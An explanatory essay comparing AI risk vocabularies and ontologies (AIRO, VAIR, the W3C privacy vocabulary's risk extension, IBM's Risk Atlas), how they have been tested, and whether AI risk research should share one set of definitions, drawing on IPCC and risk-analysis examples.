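AIRO and VAIR now form part of the Data Privacy Vocabulary, which a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) started in 2019. It originally described how organisations handle personal data, mainly under the EU's data protection law. After Golpayegani and colleagues found that the vocabularies overlapped, the group agreed to extend its scope to AI. The group created new extensions for AI and for the AI Act, and expanded its existing ones for technology and risk. Companies can still use AIRO and VAIR separately.

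Esteves, Golpayegani and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Extension*, describe version 2.1 of the part on risk. It is a report by the community group and not a W3C standard. (The group has since reached at least version 2.3, from which somebody generated the schema on the page *DPV*.)

Esteves and colleagues handle awkward entries differently from VAIR, keeping one large list of terms and marking the roles each term could play. Human error, their example, is a source of risk when a developer introduces a bug, a risk when a user might accidentally delete data, and a consequence when a developer restores the wrong backup after a data breach. Whoever documents a particular case decides which role applies.

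| Entry | Gipiškis and colleagues | VAIR | Risk extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of transparency | In neither taxonomy | Risk source | Potential source, risk or consequence |
| Bias | A harm, with biased training data as a source | A consequence, with biased training data as a source | Potential source, risk or consequence |
| Over-reliance | In neither taxonomy | Impact | Potential source, risk or consequence |

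This is a more realistic way to treat bias and over-reliance, and it avoids VAIR's problem with VioGén. The officers' over-reliance can be classed as a source, while over-reliance in another case can be classed as a consequence. But the list no longer settles which role a problem has, the question that caused the confusion. Two companies could give the same problem different roles and both be using the vocabulary correctly. Each would at least have to state the role it chose, which most frameworks in the AI Risk Repository don't require.

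Some of the markings are still strange. Earthquakes and floods are marked as potential risks and potential consequences but not as potential sources, although disaster researchers would call both hazards. Rewards and payments are also marked as potential risks, perhaps because the group used ISO standards in which a risk's effect on objectives can be good.

The merged vocabulary also defines risk differently from AIRO, in which a risk is a state of uncertainty. A 2023 message to the group's mailing list, *Risk Assessment concepts*, defines a risk as a potential event and an incident as that event once it has happened. Esteves and colleagues keep this distinction. They also make "near miss" a possible status of an incident, while the OECD would count a near miss as a hazard.

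The privacy vocabulary distinguishes threats and vulnerabilities more clearly than AIRO does. Pandit, who edits the vocabulary and co-wrote AIRO, proposed treating a threat as whatever causes a risk to occur, such as unauthorised access that leads to a data breach. In the published version, a threat can exploit a vulnerability and has a separate threat source, much as in NIST's guide. A user can therefore record an intruder as the threat source, the intrusion as the threat and a weak password as the vulnerability.

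Words for probability are less consistent. Esteves and colleagues provide scales with different numbers of levels and suggest a value for each level. "Low likelihood" covers probabilities from 0 to 0.25 on the three-level scale and from 0.1 to 0.25 on the seven-level scale. The 0.04 chance that a qualified woman loses income in the CV case is therefore "low" on the three-level scale but below "low" on the seven-level scale. Users can also change the values. Anyone comparing two risk assessments that both use "low" would need to know which scale each one used.

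### IBM's Risk Atlas

The best-known commercial use of AIRO is the AI Risk Atlas, a taxonomy that IBM researchers published in 2025. According to Golpayegani and colleagues, it groups risks by where they originate: training data, inference (running a trained model), outputs, AI agents and non-technical causes. In the CV case, the skewed records would fall under training data and the rejections under outputs, so the start and end of one pathway could still appear as two risks.

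The researchers also built Risk Atlas Nexus, a tool for working with such lists, and reused AIRO in it. IBM now documents the tool as AI Atlas Nexus. Its data format has separate classes for a risk taxonomy, a risk incident, a vocabulary and a term. Judging by the class names, the format can store several frameworks side by side, each with its own terms. A company could then track which framework each entry came from, information it would lose by pasting all the entries into one spreadsheet.

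IBM's use of AIRO shows that people outside the original team found it practical enough to build on, but not whether the tool helps users identify risks more accurately than an ordinary list would.

### How well have the vocabularies been tested?

Golpayegani and colleagues tested AIRO and VAIR by encoding Proctify, VioGén and Uber's system for checking drivers' faces. If Uber's system failed to recognise a driver twice in a row, the driver lost their contract and their driver and vehicle licences. Drivers from ethnic minorities in particular reported such failures. The three cases cover different areas of life and kinds of harm, which shows that the vocabulary isn't limited to one type of system.

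The examples are also favourable cases. Golpayegani and colleagues made up Proctify to show what the vocabularies could do, and they chose the two real examples partly because detailed documents were available. Most reports of AI incidents are much less detailed, and an annotator may have to guess the source or leave it out. The researchers acknowledge that they used a limited set of illustrative examples and did not try to show that VAIR was comprehensive.

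They also ran a reasoner, which is software that draws conclusions from an ontology's statements and checks for contradictions. This check is useful, but it can miss plainly wrong statements. For example, the online documentation puts the place where someone uses an AI system in the class "hardware platform". This is presumably a copying error, and the underlying file may be correct. A reasoner using the documented version would conclude that an exam room is hardware, and would find no contradiction unless the ontology also included a statement that a room can't be hardware.

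The same applies to risk labels. Suppose an annotator reverses the relation and writes that lost income is a risk source for wrongful rejection. Under AIRO's rules, anything in that position is a risk source, so the reasoner would conclude that lost income is one. Another program that Golpayegani and colleagues used warned that some classes were not declared mutually exclusive. They left those declarations out on purpose because one thing can belong to several classes. This is sensible, but it gives the reasoner fewer ways to detect a mistake.

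Golpayegani and colleagues also examined how other people use the vocabularies. They looked at 63 studies that cite their first paper on AIRO and 58 that cite the one on VAIR. They give the total as 121, but ten studies are in both groups, so there are 111 separate studies.

Of the 63 studies, 22 (35%) reused AIRO as an ontology, and eight of 58 (14%) reused VAIR. Most of the others cited the papers as related work or for background. "Reuse" includes studies that consulted the vocabularies as a list of ideas without loading them into any software. Golpayegani and colleagues excluded citations by the lead author but not by the co-authors, and at least one study that reused AIRO has Pandit as an author. Only two studies evaluated the work. One assessed VAIR, and the other asked AI practitioners and compliance experts about the five facts for identifying high-risk systems.

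The privacy vocabulary has had less effect so far. Golpayegani and colleagues found two studies that reuse AIRO through it, including the Eticas taxonomy for auditors, which separates risks from their mechanisms. The group's agreement to the merger is also some evidence of quality, since its members had to accept each concept. But Pandit edits the group's vocabulary, so the review was not fully independent.

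Golpayegani and colleagues report no test of whether different annotators would label the same entry the same way. This is the most important gap, because a shared vocabulary's usefulness depends on people applying it consistently. If one company records over-reliance as a source and another records it as an impact, a query for sources will find only the first company's entry, however precisely the vocabulary defines the relations between terms.

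Such a test would be cheap. Two people who had not worked on the vocabulary would encode the same incident reports separately, and a researcher would compare their labels. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of entries on which the two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance matters for a list as lopsided as VAIR's. If both people assigned labels at random in VAIR's own proportions of 44 sources to 4 consequences to 5 impacts, they would agree on about 70% of entries, because most labels would be "source". If they actually agreed on 85%, kappa would be only about 0.49, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

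The test should include entries that are hard to classify, such as bias, low accuracy and over-reliance, since nearly everyone will agree that a broken leg is an impact. The Uber and VioGén cases would be a good start, because Golpayegani and colleagues have published encodings of them to compare against.

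## Should everyone use one vocabulary?

People who work on AI risk probably should not all use one vocabulary. Shared definitions help those who have to add up or compare results, such as auditors who check similar products. But getting everyone to adopt the same definitions would be much harder, and experience in risk analysis and climate science suggests that many would ignore them. It is easier for authors to say which definitions they use and how those relate to other people's.

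### What a shared vocabulary would offer

Researchers can build on each other's work more easily when they all count the same things. If all incident databases defined "incident" the same way, a researcher could pool their records and look for trends. At present, two officials could agree on every fact about the cyclist's near miss and still disagree about whether to count it as an incident, because they use different definitions.

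Shared terms also make audits comparable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from older industries. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Each industry can compare its own designs because everyone in it uses the same measure. But aviation measures failures per hour while the nuclear industry measures deaths per year, so neither needed to share a vocabulary with the other.

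*AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 agenda by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, proposes a standard taxonomy for AI security. It argues that without a common language, funders, researchers and policymakers may work in isolation and miss chances to collaborate. Its examples are "AI security", "trustworthiness", "alignment" and "control" rather than "risk" and "harm". "AI security", for instance, can refer to the effects of AI on national security or to the protection of AI systems from hackers.

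Fourteen experts rated the importance of the agenda's candidate projects, and seven others rated the effort required. The taxonomy came ninth in the published list of the most cost-effective projects but missed the top ten for importance, scoring about 15 while the top ten scored between 35 and 47. The experts seem to have considered it useful for the effort required but not urgent.

People can use the same term and still measure different things. AI developers already share the term "marginal risk", but Ziosi and colleagues found that they measure it against different baselines, including human performance, a company's previous model and competitors' models. If each new model raises some risk by 10% over the previous one, every release looks like a small change against that baseline, but after seven releases the risk has almost doubled. A common vocabulary would have to specify the baseline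 to prevent this.

### Where a single vocabulary gets in the way

People sometimes need different words because they have different jobs. *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020) describes an example from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. "Hazard" implies that something could do damage, but scientists who study the physical climate often don't know whom a change will hurt. A warmer winter might ruin a ski resort and help a farmer. So these scientists use a neutral term, "climatic impact driver", and keep "hazard" for cases where somebody has identified an adverse consequence. People who test AI models face a similar problem, since a model's skill at biology can help both a vaccine researcher and a terrorist.

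A standard can also fix one field's assumptions before other fields have contributed. In *The strong power of standards in the safety and risk fields*, Aven and Ylönen (2019) observe that ISO 31000 has gained influence despite strong criticism of its quality, and ask whether such standards threaten the fields' development. If everyone working on AI had used its definition of risk, an employer whose only objective was cheap hiring could have left the rejected women's losses out of its assessment. Gekker and colleagues also warn that standardising too early can suppress useful differences in approach.

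Finally, one event can reasonably belong to several categories. Reisinger and colleagues give the example of people who migrate because of climate change and then suffer poor health. An assessment of why they left could treat this as a risk from climate change itself, while an assessment of how to protect migrants' health could treat it as a risk from people's response to climate change. The IPCC doesn't require its authors to choose, provided they explain what causes the poor health and how uncertain it is.

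These are good arguments against using one vocabulary for every purpose, but they are weaker against using one for a particular task. For example, a law that requires companies to report incidents has to define "incident".

### Do companies say "risk" to avoid saying "harm"?

Pownall and Kanayama argue that focusing on risk instead of harm lets companies deflect accountability, because it makes damage that has already happened sound speculative. Their argument combines a claim about motive, that companies choose the word "risk" for this purpose, with a claim about effect, that the word draws attention away from existing damage whatever the reason for choosing it.

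Pownall and Kanayama offer no evidence for the motive, such as internal emails or drafts in which a company replaced "harm" with "risk". Two of their examples count against it, since they criticise Microsoft and Google DeepMind for using "harm" too loosely. Companies could also use "risk" for an innocent reason, because deciding whether to release a product means writing about harm that hasn't happened yet. Still, the claim is plausible, since a company's lawyers might well prefer "risk" because "harm" sounds like an admission.

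The claim about effect matters more, because a rejected applicant is no better off if the company chose its words innocently. Pownall and Kanayama give no data for this claim either, but it would be easy to test. A researcher could give two groups accounts of the CV system that differ only in whether they say "risk of discrimination" or "harm from discrimination", then ask each group what the employer owes the women it rejected.

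Pownall and Kanayama define risks as impacts that "will occur", which makes their argument harder to follow because the usual sense of the word involves uncertainty. Reisinger and colleagues tell IPCC authors to call an adverse consequence a trade-off instead of a risk if it is certain, as when more air conditioning increases demand for electricity. Pownall and Kanayama need the usual sense themselves when they later complain about "speculative risks", since an impact that will occur isn't speculative.

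"Will occur" is closer to the truth when a system affects many people. Each qualified woman in the original CV case has a 0.04 chance of losing income. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none of the 1,000 applicants loses income is

$$(1 - 0.04)^{1000} \approx 2 \times 10^{-18}$$

so it is practically certain that somebody will. An employer who reported only "a risk of lost income" would be right about each applicant but would mislead readers about the group. It would be clearer to report that the system will probably cost about 40 women their income next year, and how many it has already affected.

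To prevent harm, regulators also have to discuss it before it happens. Coleman and colleagues point out that regulators have often acted only after AI caused harm, and argue that focusing on risk can prevent serious harms. Red-teaming, in which people with permission attack a system to find its weaknesses, depends on taking those weaknesses seriously before they hurt anyone. Pownall and Kanayama partly agree, since they support long-term research as long as it doesn't overshadow present harms.

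But Coleman and colleagues also show how easily talk of risk can obscure what has already happened. They say that "risk" implies something that has not yet occurred, then illustrate it with Amazon's recruiting tool, which by their own account did favour men. Any woman whom such a tool had already rejected would need a remedy, because prevention would come too late for her.

### What divides ethics and safety researchers

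Academic researchers are also divided over present and future harm. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. It found that the ethics papers had long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while the safety papers were mostly attempts to anticipate what capable systems might do.

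The two groups also use some of the same words for different problems. Both want AI systems to be explainable, for instance, but a system could satisfy one group and not the other. Ethics researchers have studied whether people can understand an automated decision and act on the explanation. Safety researchers have concentrated more on a model's internal workings, so that they can monitor and control it.

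Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify how AI ethics and AI safety papers dealt with the other field, and it put 95.4% of them under "disengagement". They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring also includes papers that had no reason to mention the other field. Only 1.48% of the ethics papers and 0.34% of the safety papers rejected the other field's approach outright. The study didn't cover social media or online forums, where arguments may be fiercer.

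The classification is also uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, they at first agreed only moderately with the model, with a kappa of 0.48 on how far a paper engaged with the other field and 0.38 on how far it combined the two. The kappas rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher values don't measure independent agreement.

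A common definition of "harm" might help these researchers understand each other's papers, but it wouldn't settle how to divide money between addressing discrimination today and preventing a possible catastrophe later. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh instead call for a shared vocabulary for disagreement that would separate disputes about facts from conflicts of values. For example, how many women lose income because of the CV system is a question of fact, but whether preventing this should take priority over research on losing control of AI is partly a question of values.

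### A glossary with seven definitions of risk

When the Society for Risk Analysis was new, it set up a committee to define "risk". *The Words of Risk Analysis* quotes Kaplan's recollection that the committee worked for four years and then gave up, suggesting that authors define risk in their own way as long as they explained clearly what they meant.

The society's later glossary deliberately allows several definitions. In *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*, Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018) write that agreeing on one unified set "is not realistic", and they give seven definitions of risk. Each had to be logical, precise and understandable, and the committee had to accept the reasoning behind it. They mention ISO's definition, "effect of uncertainty on objectives", separately from the seven and say that people can interpret it in different ways.

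The glossary's most useful step is to separate risk from its measurement. Aven and colleagues list expected loss and Kaplan and Garrick's triplets as measures, and say that no measure is the risk itself. In the CV case, one analyst might report a 0.04 chance of losing €5,000 and another an expected loss of €200. Under the glossary, they have measured the same risk in two ways, so they can discuss which figure is more useful instead of arguing about what risk is.

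Most of the other terms are less ambiguous. "Harm" and "hazard" have one definition each, while "vulnerability" has several. "Threat" can mean any risk source, even an earthquake, or, more narrowly, an intention to attack.

The glossary gave researchers definitions they could cite, and the AI Risk Repository adopted the first of the glossary's seven definitions of risk. But in a later guide to its principles, the Society for Risk Analysis (2020) said that risk analysis still lacked clarity and consensus, and that this "chaotic" situation hampered effective risk management.

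### How the climate panel changed its terms

The IPCC tried to move its field from one set of definitions to another. In its 2001 and 2007 reports, vulnerability depended on exposure, sensitivity and capacity to adapt, and "exposure" described the hazard, such as the intensity of a drought. In 2012 and 2014, the panel adopted an approach closer to that of disaster research, in which risk depends on hazard, exposure and vulnerability. "Exposure" now meant the people and things in harm's way, and was no longer part of vulnerability.

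In *Has the IPCC's revised vulnerability concept been well adopted?*, Estoque, Ishtiaque and colleagues (2022) reviewed 464 studies of climate vulnerability from 2017 to 2020 to check whether researchers had adopted the revised concept.

| Concept of vulnerability | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The IPCC's old concept | 201 | 43% |
| The IPCC's revised concept | 16 | 3% |
| Similar to the revised concept, without citing the IPCC for it | 6 | 1% |
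| Other concepts | 241 | 52% |

Some researchers kept the old concept so they could compare their results with earlier studies. Comparability is one of the main arguments for a single vocabulary, but here it discouraged researchers from adopting the new one. Others cited the new reports but still used the old three-part definition, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the change. Estoque and colleagues partly blame the IPCC for not properly explaining the revision or saying whether the old concept was still valid.

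The review probably understates the new concept's success. It covered only papers with "climate" and "vulnerability" in the title, so it missed many studies of climate risk, where researchers were more likely to use the new terms. The change also helped bring together research on climate adaptation and disasters, and it reached policymakers. Climate-ADAPT, the EU's website on adapting to climate change, now uses the IPCC's terms in its guidance.

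The IPCC can set rules for its own authors, who write the most influential reports in their field, but it still had trouble changing how other researchers used one word. No organisation has comparable authority over research on AI risk.

### Stating definitions and mapping them

Ziosi and colleagues show that stating one's definitions takes little work. They explain that they use ISO 31000 for their paper's structure but give priority to ISO/IEC Guide 51 for its content, because they are concerned with safety. They write "risk mitigation" instead of ISO 31000's "risk treatment" because treatment can include passing a risk to someone else, which doesn't reduce the harm. Slattery, Chin and Gipiškis are among the co-authors, although their own frameworks divide AI risk differently.

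Ziosi and colleagues make one slip when they refer readers to ISO 31073 for the paper's risk management terms, because that standard uses the broader definition of risk that they had decided not to put first.

Authors can go further and publish a mapping, which states how their terms relate to other people's. An online glossary at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, lists several bodies' definitions of risk side by side. This helps readers notice the differences, but a mapping would also say which terms are broader, narrower or simply different. A few entries might look like this:

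| Published term | Compared with | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| "AI hazard" (OECD) | "Hazard" in safety engineering | Broader: includes near misses |
| "Threat" (Aven and colleagues) | "Threat" as a deliberate attacker | Broader: includes earthquakes |
| "Vulnerability" (IPCC, 2001 and 2007) | "Vulnerability" (IPCC, from 2012) | Broader: includes the intensity of the hazard |
| "Residual risk" (some corporate finance) | "Residual risk" (IPCC) | Different: consequences that nobody can assign a probability, compared with the risk left after precautions |

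The IPCC asks its authors to convert other researchers' findings into the panel's terms, then explain those terms to readers who use the words differently. A bank, for example, may use "risk" for results that are better than expected as well as worse.

A mapping can't recover information that nobody recorded. If a database doesn't distinguish near misses from injuries, someone has to reread the original reports to separate them. Mappings also go out of date. One that used the IPCC's 2007 definition of "vulnerability" would have been wrong by 2012, so each entry should cite the edition of the definition it refers to.
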